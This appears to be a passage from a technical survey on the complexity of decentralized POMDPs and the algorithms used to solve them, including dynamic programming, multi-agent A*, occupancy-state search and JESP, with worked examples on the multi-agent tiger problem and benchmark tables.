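Since P and NEXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. How much more time the problem needs is uncertain. Trying every pair of policies takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that any algorithm would "most likely" take that long in the worst case. In the 2002 version, they wrote more cautiously that the problem needs more than exponential time if EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, differs from NEXP. That could still be far less than doubly exponential time.

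Most complexity theorists believe that EXP and NEXP differ, but proving it would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, states that solving a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. NEXP-completeness doesn't depend on this hypothesis. The translation from the tiling puzzle is valid without it, and so is the theorem that separates P from NEXP.

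The refutation does bear on the belief that doubly exponential time is necessary, because it led to a slightly faster way to replace guessing with search. A post on Computational Complexity gives the bound, which Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out. If a machine that can guess solves a problem in T steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in about

2^(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))

steps, with a constant factor in the exponent. For a problem in NEXP, T might be 2ⁿ. The exponent is then roughly 2ⁿ (log n)³ / √n, which still grows exponentially, so the method still takes doubly exponential time.

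### Which special cases are easier

A planner's own problem may have structure that the tiling construction lacks. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) classifies several such cases. The table combines its results with others, and every row except the last is for a short, finite horizon.

| Version of the problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Dec-MDP with free, unlimited communication | P-complete |
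| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with free, unlimited communication | PSPACE-complete |
| General Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| The same, with a goal to reach or a price on messages | NEXP-complete |
| Two competing teams | complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |
| Infinite horizon | undecidable |

If the players in a Dec-MDP can share all their observations without penalty, they both know the state, and the problem becomes the joint MDP. In a Dec-POMDP, sharing everything still leaves part of the state hidden, so the players face an ordinary POMDP together. If sending messages reduces the reward, the full difficulty returns, because the penalty may be so large that the players never send any.

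**Independence.** Two rovers on a grid have to meet but can't see each other. Each knows its own position, and neither affects where the other goes or what it observes. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a rover then needs to know only its current position and the time, because its earlier positions give no information about the other rover. With 100 positions and 10 steps, its policy is a table with 1,000 entries, whereas a table covering every sequence of ten positions would have 10²⁰. A pair of the smaller tables is short enough for a program to check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

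It is also NP-hard, as a smaller version of the tiling interrogation shows. This version uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to give every two connected vertices of a graph different colours. Each player is sent to a random vertex and names a colour for it. The reward is −1 if they name different colours for the same vertex or the same colour for connected vertices, and 0 otherwise. They can earn 0 on average only if a valid colouring exists. The input lists every vertex, so the state can record both players' positions and a policy is only as long as that list, whereas the tiling puzzle's board is exponentially larger than its description.

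The rover problem is hard because of the shared reward. If that reward were the sum of one reward for each rover, the problem would split into two separate MDPs.

**Goals.** Having a goal to reach can make the problem easier when combined with independence. Goldman and Zilberstein argue that if there is one goal and all actions have the same cost, each player should take the shortest route to their part of it, which makes the problem P-complete. A goal doesn't help by itself, because the players in the tiling problem could have the goal of passing the check.

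Their argument holds if we also assume that hurrying never lowers the chance of arriving in time. Without this assumption, the route that is shortest on average may be worth less because it is more likely to miss the deadline. Suppose a rover has ten steps, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for meeting the other rover. A safe route takes five steps. A short cut takes one step with probability 0.9 and 21 steps otherwise, so it takes three on average. If the other rover is certain to arrive, the safe route is worth 100 − 5 = 95. The short cut is worth 90 − 1.9 = 88.1, because it misses the deadline a tenth of the time.

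When there are several possible meeting places, Goldman and Zilberstein add the condition that neither player ever gains by switching to a different meeting place on the way. The planner can then solve a pair of single-player MDPs for each meeting place and pick the best pair.

They leave open whether independence makes planning any easier when part of the state is hidden from both players. They conjecture that each player then needs the whole sequence of observations, as in the general case.

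In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) study two teams with opposite interests whose members all have private observations. They prove that deciding whether one team can secure a positive expected reward is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a given class in one step. The checker needs one here because, once a policy for the first team is written down, it must still search the second team's joint policies for a reply that defeats it.

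The extra difficulty comes from coordination within the opposing team. If each side has one player who remembers everything they have seen and may randomise, a linear program proportional in size to the game tree computes the value. The tree is exponentially large, so this takes exponential time. If EXP and NEXP differ, planning is therefore easier for two opponents with private observations than for two partners, because partners have to coordinate their answers in advance, while opponents can each protect themselves by randomising.

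Infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are undecidable because infinite-horizon POMDPs are, and a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP in which one player has nothing to do. Infinite-horizon two-player Dec-MDPs are undecidable too, since the idle player can be the one who sees the state.

### Whether an approximate answer is easier

The tiling proof concerns the exact value and can depend on a tiny difference. On a board with n = 1,024, breaking one rule for one pair of cells lowers the value by 1/n⁴, or about 10⁻¹². A planner with an error tolerance of 0.01 couldn't distinguish such a failure from success.

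Multiplying every reward by n⁴ removes this escape. The best expected reward is then 0 if the puzzle has a solution and −1 or less if it doesn't, so any method with an error below one half would determine which is the case. The rewards are still short enough to write down, because n⁴ takes only 41 binary digits in this example. Goldman and Zilberstein credit Rabinovich and colleagues (2003) with the general result that even approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP has the complexity of NEXP.

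Single-player results show that approximation is hard even when each reward must lie between 0 and 1, a restriction that rules out multiplying the rewards. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites several proofs that finding the value of a POMDP to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard. Dec-POMDPs are at least as hard, since they include POMDPs as a special case.

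### When the observations are informative

Golowich and colleagues point out that one of the classic hardness proofs for POMDPs uses a player who observes nothing. They ask how much easier planning becomes if every observation gives some information about the state.

They measure this with a number g between 0 and 1. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and compare the observations that each would lead the player to expect. The condition is

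Σ over o of |P(o | b) − P(o | b′)| ≥ g × Σ over s of |b(s) − b′(s)|

The condition requires beliefs that differ a lot to predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has g = 0.5. In the tiger problem, g is 0.7 when both players listen. But after either player opens a door, the sounds are random and g is 0, so the problem as a whole doesn't meet the condition.

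If g is above 0 at every step, old observations soon stop mattering. Suppose a player forgets everything except the last t steps and starts again from a uniform belief at that point. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total difference between her belief and the correct one is, on average, at most

(1 − g⁴)ᵗ × S

where S is the number of states. For two states and g = 0.7, this falls below 0.01 after 20 steps. The planner can therefore run backward induction over recent histories only. With A actions, O observations and H steps, finding a policy within ε of the optimum takes about

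H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) / g⁴)

steps, where C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If H doubles, the number of complete histories is squared, while the window of recent steps grows by a fixed amount.

The guarantee is less useful for noisy sensors, because the factor 1/g⁴ is already 10,000 at g = 0.1. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states, which excludes a robot with a thousand possible positions and a sensor that only detects bumps.

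### The lower bounds that relied on the refuted hypothesis

The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but their two main lower bounds do.

According to one of them, no algorithm can do substantially better, so even for a fixed g there is no polynomial-time method. This no longer follows, because the hypothesis has been refuted. A polynomial-time algorithm may exist, but nobody has used the refutation to find one. As Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, refuting the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

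A slightly weaker assumption might restore most of the bound. Results of this form usually encode an n-variable formula as a planning problem of size about 2^√n. If this one does too, a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. The exponent in OpenAI's new algorithm is about n log log n / √(log n), which is much closer to n, so the algorithm gives little reason to expect such a planner.

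The other bound concerns a weaker condition, in which any two states must produce different observations but mixtures of states need not. Suppose the state consists of two digits, and at each step a sensor reports the position and value of one digit chosen at random. Any two states produce different reports on average, but a player who thinks the state is 00 or 11 with equal probability expects the same reports as one who thinks it is 01 or 10. Golowich and colleagues showed that the time needed under this condition is exponential in some power of the problem's size, but their proof relies on the same hypothesis, so it no longer supports the bound either.

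The PSPACE-hardness of general POMDPs doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the refutation leaves the case for some condition on the observations intact.

### Informative observations with several players

Finding the optimal value of a two-player Dec-MDP is NEXP-hard even when the players' combined observations identify the state exactly, which gives g = 1.

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, obtain a quasi-polynomial algorithm by also requiring the players to share some of what they observe. In one example, the players share everything with a one-step delay. The shared history still grows with time, but the planner can keep only a recent window of it, as with a single player.

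Their method also requires that the players' past policies don't affect what can be inferred from the shared history about the state and the private information. This removes the obstacle in the signalling game, where the leader couldn't interpret a red button without knowing the follower's rule. Backward induction then works over the shared histories.

Liu and Zhang prove, without using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that dropping either informative observations or sharing makes the problem PSPACE-hard, even for approximate equilibria. Full sharing without informative observations leaves an ordinary POMDP. When observations are informative but not shared, the player who sees the state may be unable to act on it or tell anyone.

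An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and its value may be far below the leader's optimal best-response value. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both push left, 1 if both push right and 0 otherwise. Pushing right together is an equilibrium, because a robot that switched alone would reduce the reward to 0. Liu and Zhang also give quasi-polynomial methods for finding the best pair of policies, but these need further assumptions. For some patterns of sharing, the reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one player's action. The box-pushing robots don't satisfy this, because the value of one robot's push depends on what the other does.

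## Running exact algorithms and finding where they stop

Exact algorithms for Dec-POMDPs avoid checking every pair of policies, but each eventually runs out of memory or time. On the two-player tiger problem, early ones reached three or four steps. Later ones have found good policies for 100 steps but have not proved them optimal.

### Building policies from the last step

One approach builds policy trees backwards from the last step. With one step left in the tiger problem, each player has three trees: listen, open left and open right. A two-step tree has a first action and a one-step tree to follow after each of the two sounds, so there are 3 × 3² = 27 two-step trees. Each added step turns n trees into 3n².

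Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, slow this growth by pruning. The leader is now uncertain about both the hidden state and the tree that the follower will use from here on, so her belief is a probability distribution over pairs of a state and a follower tree. Each of her own trees has an expected reward for every pair. A tree is dominated, and the planner can delete it, if at every possible belief some other tree does at least as well.

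A linear program can test whether a tree can be deleted by searching for a belief at which it beats all the others. Bernstein and colleagues also give an equivalent test that checks for a random mixture of other trees that does at least as well for every combination. Deleting some of the leader's trees leaves fewer combinations to check for the follower's trees, so the planner may then be able to delete some of those too. The planner repeats this until neither list shrinks.

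In the tiger problem, if the leader's tree opens a door on the first step, the tiger then moves and the next sound she hears is random. Suppose the tree then opens the right door after a sound from the left and listens after a sound from the right. It does exactly as well as tossing a coin between two trees that ignore the sound, one that opens the right door and one that listens, so the planner can delete it. Of the nine two-step trees that begin by opening a given door, only the three that ignore the next sound need to stay. With three trees for each door and the nine that begin by listening, at most 15 of the 27 trees remain.

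Applying this observation at every step reduces 2,187 three-step trees to 255, and 14 million four-step trees to 65,535. But the planner must also store a value for each pair of leader and follower trees in each state. With 65,535 trees per player and two states, that is 8.6 billion numbers, or about 69 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The full test may delete more trees, but it has to keep any tree that is best at some belief, however strange. For example, listening and then opening the door the sound came from is the leader's best plan if the follower is sure to open the tiger's door, whichever door that is.

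Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested the method in a symposium version of the paper, on a machine with two gigabytes of memory. In their problem, two computers share a channel that can carry only one message at a time, and they receive a reward of 1 for each message that gets through. Without pruning, the program ran out of memory after three steps. With pruning, it kept only about 1 percent of the trees it would otherwise have had, but still finished only four steps.

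Pruning is safe when the players share a reward, because it always leaves at least one optimal pair of trees. When their rewards differ, it can delete the leader's best commitment. In the matrix game used earlier to compare definitions, U earns the leader 1 more than D whatever the follower does, so pruning would delete D, even though committing to D earns her 2 and committing to U earns her only 1.

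For infinite horizons, Bernstein and colleagues apply the same idea to controllers, finite sets of memory nodes with rules for choosing actions and moving between nodes. Each round adds a node for every possible way to choose an action and a next node for each observation, then removes nodes that a mixture of others can replace. With discounting, the method comes within any chosen ε of the optimum after finitely many rounds. However, the number of nodes can grow as fast as the number of trees. In the tiger problem, a controller with 10 nodes would grow to 310 after one round and almost 289,000 after two if the planner removed none.

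### Searching from the first step

Pruning starts at the last step, before the planner knows which situations will arise, so it has to allow for every belief. *MAA∗* (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2005) starts from the known first step instead. Its algorithm, multi-agent A∗, adapts the standard search method A∗. It extends pairs of partial policies one step at a time, using an upper bound to choose which pair to extend next.

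Let φ be a pair of policies for the first t steps. Its upper bound is

F(φ) = V(φ) + Σ over s of P(s | φ) × u(s)

where V(φ) is the expected reward from those t steps, P(s | φ) is the probability of ending in state s, and u(s) is at least as large as anything the players could earn from s in the remaining steps. The algorithm always extends the pair with the highest F. It stops when it has a complete pair whose value is at least as high as every remaining bound, which proves that the pair is optimal.

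The simplest choice for u is the value of the joint MDP, in which both players see the state. With one step left in the tiger problem, u is 20, because players who knew where the tiger was would open the other door together. For a two-step problem, the nine possible first moves have these bounds:

| First move | Number of pairs | Expected reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 18 |
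| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 5 |
| One opens, the other listens | 4 | −46 | −26 |
| They open different doors | 2 | −100 | −80 |

Each of the nine first moves has 81 possible second steps. Extending "both listen" finds the policy of listening twice, which is worth −4. The search must still extend the two moves with a bound of 5, but it can skip the other six because they cannot reach −4. It therefore evaluates 9 + 3 × 81 = 252 of the 738 possible pairs, including the nine first moves. Szer and colleagues also report 252.

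The three-step problem works the same way. The best value is 5.19, and 16 of the two-step pairs have a bound above that. One of them, listening and then opening the door away from the sound, is worth −14.175 over two steps, so its bound is 5.825. Each of the 16 has 6,561 possible third steps, which brings the total to 105,228 evaluations, again matching the reported figure, compared with 4.8 million complete three-step pairs.

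### Tighter bounds

The joint MDP gives a loose bound because it assumes the players see where the tiger is at every step. Szer and colleagues suggest two alternatives. All three versions assume the players learn the state when the partial policy ends, but they differ in what the players can observe afterwards. The first alternative lets them share their observations, which makes the rest of the problem a POMDP. The second keeps the observations private and runs multi-agent A∗ again on the remaining steps.

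The table gives the resulting values of u for the tiger problem.

| Steps left | See the state | Share observations | Private observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 60 | 30.8 | 16 |

With two steps left, for example, players who learn the tiger's position once can open the correct door for a reward of 20. The tiger then moves, and their best last action is to listen, so the total is 18. Even this is well above the true value in most situations. If both players have listened once without learning where the tiger is, the last two steps are worth only 7.19.

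A tighter bound saves work only if it rules out a pair that the looser one did not. In the three-step problem, the private-observation bound for opening a door together on the first step is −15 + 18 = 3. This is below 5.19, so the search can skip extending those two moves, which saves 2 × 81 = 162 evaluations out of 105,228. With four steps, the same bound reduces evaluations from 945 million to 880 million. On the shared channel, it halves them, from 33.6 million to 16.8 million.

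Multi-agent A∗ took up to several hours to solve the four-step tiger problem on a 3.4 GHz machine with two gigabytes of memory. The optimal value is 4.80, slightly less than with three steps, because the players must act on the extra step and even listening lowers the total reward. Szer and colleagues believe theirs was the first general exact method to solve this problem. Dynamic programming runs out of memory on problems of this size, while multi-agent A∗ never had more than 19,752 pairs waiting for extension. After evaluating a complete pair, it can discard that pair unless it is the best so far.

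It runs out of time because each pair has so many possible extensions. A three-step pair has 3¹⁶, or 43 million, possible fourth steps, because each player has eight possible histories and three actions available after each. The 945 million evaluations are therefore enough to fully extend only about 22 of the 4.8 million three-step pairs. A four-step pair has 3³², or 1.9 × 10¹⁵, possible fifth steps, so fully extending one would take three weeks at a billion evaluations per second.

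The search spends much of its time proving that its answer is optimal. On the four-step channel problem, it found the optimal pair of policies within a few minutes and spent the rest of its run confirming that no other pair was better. A planner who doesn't need the proof can stop the search early, or multiply the estimate of future reward by a weight below 1 so that the search reaches complete policies sooner.

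### Merging histories and taking smaller steps

Many histories don't need separate decisions. Suppose both players have listened twice, and the leader has heard either left then right or right then left. Either way, she considers the two doors equally likely and assigns the same probability to every combination of hidden state and follower history, so an action that is best after one history is also best after the other.

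As long as both players only listen, the only relevant part of a player's history is the number of sounds from the left. Ten sounds can form 1,024 sequences but only 11 counts. Merging histories with the same count therefore reduces the number of that player's decision rules for the next step from 3¹⁰²⁴ to 3¹¹, or 177,147. Merging both players' histories this way shrinks the occupancy state from about two million entries to 2 × 11 × 11 = 242.

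Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, build this merging into multi-agent A∗ and prove that the search still finds an optimal policy. How much merging helps depends on the problem, and the planner can't merge any histories if each one gives different information about the state or the other player.

A second improvement addresses those cases. Extending a partial pair by one step is itself a small team game in which each player must choose an action for each history. The new algorithm solves this game to find the most promising extension first, and generates the others only if their bounds later become the highest in the queue. It doesn't have to create all 43 million extensions of a three-step pair when the search uses only a few.

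*Recursive small-step multi-agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops and colleagues, 2023) goes further by splitting each extension into many small ones. The search chooses one action for one history at a time, rather than both players' complete decision rules together. In the four-step tiger problem, one choice among 43 million becomes 16 successive choices among three. There are as many complete policies as before, but the search can now reject many of them together. If four of the 16 choices bring the bound below the best known value, the search can skip the 3¹² = 531,441 ways of making the other 12. "Recursive" refers to the bounds, which come from shorter versions of the same problem, as in the private-observation column above.

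The group's next paper, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (Koops et al., 2024), gives up the guarantee of optimality to reach much longer horizons. It reports results for up to 2,000 steps within a ten-minute limit. On a problem in which two robots collect cans and recharge their batteries, every run that finished 2,000 steps gave the same value, 6,154.94. On the shared channel with 1,000 steps, however, the values ranged from 900.56 to 905.18, so at least some of those policies are not optimal.

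These policies depend only on a sliding window of recent history. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, point out that the window has to be small, because the number of possible histories still grows exponentially with the window's length. This approach would fail on a problem in which an early observation matters much later.

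### Searching over occupancy states

Multi-agent A∗ treats two partial policies as different even if they lead to the same occupancy state. Searching over occupancy states avoids this duplication, which affects eight of the nine first moves in the tiger problem.

The occupancy-state method of Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016) uses heuristic search value iteration, described earlier for the guard and the burglar, but tightens the lower and upper bounds at occupancy states instead of beliefs. The value is convex in the occupancy state, so each linear function the planner computes at one occupancy state is a valid lower bound at all the others. The method also merges equivalent histories.

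The bottleneck is the backup, which chooses a pair of decision rules at each occupancy state. This is a team problem because the best action for one player after each history depends on what the other does after each of their own histories. In the worst case, the planner has to try every pair of rules. Dibangoye and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program that usually avoids this, but it can still take too long when the players have many histories.

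### Choosing one player's rule at a time

Peralez and colleagues split each backup in two. At each time step, the planner chooses the leader's decision rule and then the follower's. In the game itself, the players still act simultaneously and the follower doesn't learn the leader's action, so the problem is unchanged, but the planner makes twice as many decisions.

Suppose the leader's rule δ₁ is fixed, and α(s′, h₁o₁, h₂o₂) is a linear function that gives the value of some fixed pair of policies from the next step onwards. The value of the follower's action a₂ is then

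Q(s, h₁, h₂, a₂) = R(s, δ₁(h₁), a₂) + γ Σ over s′, o₁ and o₂ of T(s′ | s, δ₁(h₁), a₂) × Z(o₁, o₂ | s′, δ₁(h₁), a₂) × α(s′, h₁o₁, h₂o₂)

and his best action after history h₂ is the one that maximises

Σ over s and h₁ of μ(s, h₁, h₂) × Q(s, h₁, h₂, a₂)

This calculation involves only one of his histories, so the planner can choose an action for each history separately. After three sounds in the tiger problem, there are eight histories with three possible actions each, so the planner computes 24 sums instead of evaluating 6,561 complete rules. The modified Bellman update for assistance games has the same advantage, because the planner can choose the human's best action separately for each possible goal.

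The planner chooses the leader's rule in the same way, using linear functions that each assume a fixed follower rule at the current step. It repeats the calculation for every stored function and keeps the best result. The running time is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored functions.

### Why this does not contradict NEXP-completeness

The occupancy state is itself exponentially large. Peralez and colleagues show that the time for one backup grows in proportion to (A × O)^τ, where A is the number of actions, O is the number of joint observations and τ counts the planner's steps. For the simultaneous backup, the exponent also contains an exponential expression, so the new method reduces the worst-case time for a backup from doubly to singly exponential in the horizon. This is a large improvement, but the time is still far from polynomial in the length of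 the input.

The number of stored functions also limits the planner, because when it picks the leader's rule, it considers only the follower rules for which it has a function. Suppose both players have heard one sound, one step remains, and the only stored function assumes that the follower always opens the right door. The leader's best reply is to open the right door too, whatever she heard. If the planner then recomputes the follower's rule, the follower still opens the right door. The players earn −15 on average, although they would earn −2 by listening.

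Storing a function for each of his rules would solve this, but he has nine rules after one sound, 6,561 after three and 1.9 × 10¹⁵ after five. Each backup avoids the difficulty of coordinating the players, but the planner needs so many functions that an exact calculation for every occupancy state can still take doubly exponential time.

### Results for long horizons

Peralez and colleagues test the idea with oSARSA, a learning algorithm that stores only one linear function per step. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes tries decision rules that look worse, and it occasionally accepts a worse policy, with a probability that falls over time. It converges to a near-optimal policy if it runs long enough, but there is no guarantee of how good its policy will be after a given time.

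Each run used one core of a 1.8 GHz processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and at most one hour. The table gives the best value from three runs. The last column shows results for the 2016 occupancy-state search, where available.

| Problem and number of steps | Sequential backups | Simultaneous backups | Occupancy-state search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
| Tiger, 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | 28.75 |
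| Tiger, 40 | 67.09 | 67.09 | 67.09 |
| Tiger, 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Box pushing, 10 | 224.26 | 219.19 | 223.74 |
| Box pushing, 20 | 470.43 | 441.98 | 458.10 |
| Box pushing, 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 |
| Box pushing, 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | – |

These are the values of the policies the algorithms found, and any of them could be below the optimum. The 28.75 for the 20-step tiger problem is below it, since both other methods found a policy worth 30.37. Of the methods whose figures are given here, only multi-agent A∗ has proven optima for the tiger problem, for two, three and four steps.

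The 100-step tiger result is also less impressive than it looks, because repeating short plans achieves the same values. The players can follow the optimal three-step plan, forget everything they have heard, and start again. The tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, so each repetition earns 5.191 on average. Thirty-two repetitions followed by the optimal four-step plan take exactly 100 steps and earn 32 × 5.191 + 4.80 = 170.91, the value that the sequential version found. Thirty-three repetitions and one extra step of listening earn 169.30, the value that the simultaneous version found. The best values for 10, 20 and 40 steps also match combinations of three-step and four-step plans. A policy that remembers at most the last three sounds can therefore achieve all these values, and a planner could have assembled them from the 2005 results.

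Box pushing provides better evidence for sequential backups, because the sequential version was ahead at every horizon and its policy's value was 25 percent higher at 100 steps. On the Mars rover and 3 × 3 grid problems, the simultaneous version exceeded the one-hour limit at 100 steps, while the sequential version finished. The two versions tied at every horizon on the can-collecting robots and the shared channel, so the paper's claim that the sequential version outperforms the other on all the two-player problems is too strong.

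The advantage of sequential backups over simultaneous ones grows with the number of players, since a simultaneous backup has to coordinate all of them. In a five-player version of the tiger problem, the simultaneous version ran out of time with four steps, while the sequential one completed ten.

### Adding an opponent

The same approach works if the follower wants to minimise the leader's reward and both players have private observations. An occupancy state still summarises the earlier play, and the Bellman equation becomes

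Vₜ(μ) = max over δ₁ of min over δ₂ of [ρ(μ, δ) + γ Vₜ₊₁(F(μ, δ))]

The decision rules may now randomise, because a predictable leader is easy to exploit. In *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) apply heuristic search value iteration to this problem.

An opponent makes each backup harder. When the players share a reward, the planner picks both rules, so it only has to find one good pair. With an opponent, it has to choose probabilities for the leader that do well against every rule the follower might use. Delage and colleagues do this with a linear program that can need one constraint for each of the follower's deterministic rules. In the small poker game described earlier, the gambler may hold any of eight cards when he decides whether to call a bet, so he has 2⁸ = 256 rules for that decision alone. To save time, their program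 includes only rules that have already come up during the search.

Escudie and colleagues reduce the number of constraints exponentially by using the fact that the follower can choose his reply separately for each of his histories. The last step shows how this works. Let π₁(a₁ | h₁) be the leader's probabilities and w(h₂) the part of her expected reward that comes from cases in which his history is h₂. The planner maximises the sum of w(h₂) over all his histories, subject to

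w(h₂) ≤ Σ over s, h₁ and a₁ of μ(s, h₁, h₂) × π₁(a₁ | h₁) × R(s, a₁, a₂)

for every h₂ and a₂. In the poker game, this takes 8 × 2 = 16 constraints instead of 256. At earlier steps, the planner also has to allow for what the follower might do later. The linear program for the guard and the burglar was similar, with one constraint for each state and burglar action, because there the follower knew the state.

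The value function also has a less convenient shape. With a shared reward, it is a maximum of linear functions. Against an opponent, the planner fixes only the leader's policy. The follower's best reply depends on the information in his history, so the value of the leader's policy is an average of minimums. The optimal value is the maximum of these averages, which is neither convex nor concave in general. A result at one occupancy state therefore gives less information about the others. Delage and colleagues use a bound on how fast the value can change, which Escudie and colleagues criticise as imprecise.

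Against an opponent, the planner also has to consider occupancy states that would never arise if both players followed its current plan, because the opponent can steer the game to one the leader is unprepared for. With a shared reward, the planner can ignore these states.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, try to concentrate the work on those weak points. Their algorithm keeps one policy for each player and alternates between evaluating and improving it. To evaluate the leader's policy, it computes her best-response value, which is what she earns when the follower best-responds, by treating her private history as part of the hidden state in his POMDP. It then solves a linear program for a better decision rule at each occupancy state it visits and mixes that rule into her current policy. It evaluates and improves the follower's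 policy in the same way.

On standard test games, the algorithm was competitive with earlier methods for short horizons. For longer horizons, it often found less exploitable policies in the same amount of time. The method is approximate, and its convergence proof assumes that every local improvement is exact and that the search visits enough of the relevant occupancy states. Anyone who stops it early therefore has to check how much a best-responding opponent could gain against the resulting policy.

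## Testing an approximate answer when exact planning fails

When exact planning takes too long, a planner can improve one player's policy at a time. With the other player's policy fixed, the problem is a POMDP, which is hard but much easier than a Dec-POMDP. Nair and colleagues used this idea in Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), a method for players who share a reward. JESP can stop far below the optimum, so the planner has to check the answer.

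### Alternating best responses

JESP starts from any pair of policies. It fixes the follower's policy and computes the leader's best response, then fixes the leader's new policy and computes the follower's best response. It repeats these steps until neither player can improve.

In the three-step tiger problem, if both players start by always listening, the value is −6. The leader's best response is to listen twice and then open the door away from the sounds if both came from the same side. This raises the value to −0.28. The follower's best response is to adopt the same rule, which raises it to 5.19. Neither player can then improve the value alone, so the search stops, in this case at the optimum.

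The value never falls, because a player can always keep the old policy, and any gain for one player is a gain for both. If players switch only when the new policy is strictly better, the search can't return to an earlier pair of policies. There are finitely many deterministic policies for a finite horizon, so the search must stop.

But it only ever considers changing one policy at a time. Suppose two robots choose a direction in which to push a box, and both earn the amount shown:

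| | Follower pushes left | Follower pushes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pushes left | 10 | 0 |
| Leader pushes right | 0 | 5 |

If the follower starts by pushing right, the leader's best response is to push right too. Either robot would then lower the reward from 5 to 0 by switching alone, so the search stops at 5. The pair is an equilibrium, and 5 is the correct best-response value of pushing right. But the optimal best-response value is 10, because if the leader commits to pushing left, the follower pushes left too.

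The tiger problem has much worse equilibria. If the follower always opens the right-hand door, the tiger's position is reset at random at every step, and the leader never learns where it is. Her best response is to open the right-hand door with him, which gives an average reward of −15 per step. With an infinite horizon and γ = 0.9, this equilibrium has a value of −150, while the best known policies have a value of about 13.45.

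### The partner's history as hidden state

To compute the leader's best response, JESP uses the belief introduced earlier, a probability b(s, h₂) for each combination of hidden state and follower history. If she takes action a₁ and observes o₁, the new belief is proportional to

b′(s′, h₂o₂) = Σ over s of b(s, h₂) × T(s′ | s, a₁, π₂(h₂)) × Z(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, π₂(h₂))

The planner divides by the total so the probabilities add up to 1. It lists every belief she could reach, then works backwards from the last step to find her best action at each belief.

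In the tiger problem, each belief leads to at most six others, because the player has three actions and can hear two sounds. Before the last of seven steps, there can be up to 6⁶ = 46,656 beliefs, each with 128 entries. Nair and colleagues solved the seven-step problem in 30 seconds on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. A simpler version of JESP in the same paper, which tries all of a player's policies, took over five minutes on the three-step problem.

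### Policies with limited memory

With an infinite horizon, the follower's history grows without limit. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving each player a controller with finitely many memory nodes. The leader then needs a belief about the follower's current node instead of his whole history. If the follower's controller has six nodes, there are only 12 combinations of tiger position and node, however long the game lasts.

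Their version, Inf-JESP, can't solve each POMDP exactly, so it uses an approximate solver. It keeps the old controller unless the new one is better, so the value still never falls. But the search may stop because the solver failed to find an improvement that exists, so the result is only approximately an equilibrium. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to problems for which the planner has a simulator but no table of probabilities. This version, MC-JESP, builds the controller node by node, simulating many possible futures to choose each node's action.

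Limiting memory can itself lower the players' reward. Bernstein and colleagues give an example in which both players should press button A in one state and B in the other, but can't tell the states apart. Pressing correctly moves the process to the other state. If they gain 1 for pressing correctly and lose 1 otherwise, players without memory who toss separate coins lose 0.5 per step on average. If they share a coin toss that both can see, they average 0. With two memory nodes each and a known starting state, they can alternate between A and B and gain 1 at every step.

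### Faster best responses in deterministic problems

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of JESP for problems in which only the starting state is uncertain. In one of its test problems, two robots cross a grid of roads, some of which may be blocked. The robots know the probability that each road is blocked, but find out whether it is blocked only when they reach one end of it. The results of moving and looking are not otherwise random.

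If the partner's controller is also deterministic, the best-response POMDP is deterministic. Observations can then only rule out possible starting states, and a specialised solver uses this fact. Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP) computes each robot's first policy by assuming its partner sees the whole state, then alternates between the robots, computing each one's best response to the other.

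The table gives average discounted rewards, with running times in seconds in brackets. In the collecting problem, two robots deliver boxes whose starting positions are unknown.

| Problem | States | Inf-JESP | MC-JESP | IDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 3 × 3 grid, 5 uncertain | 2,592 | 918.37 (23.8) | 874.39 (159) | 912.71 (1.8) |
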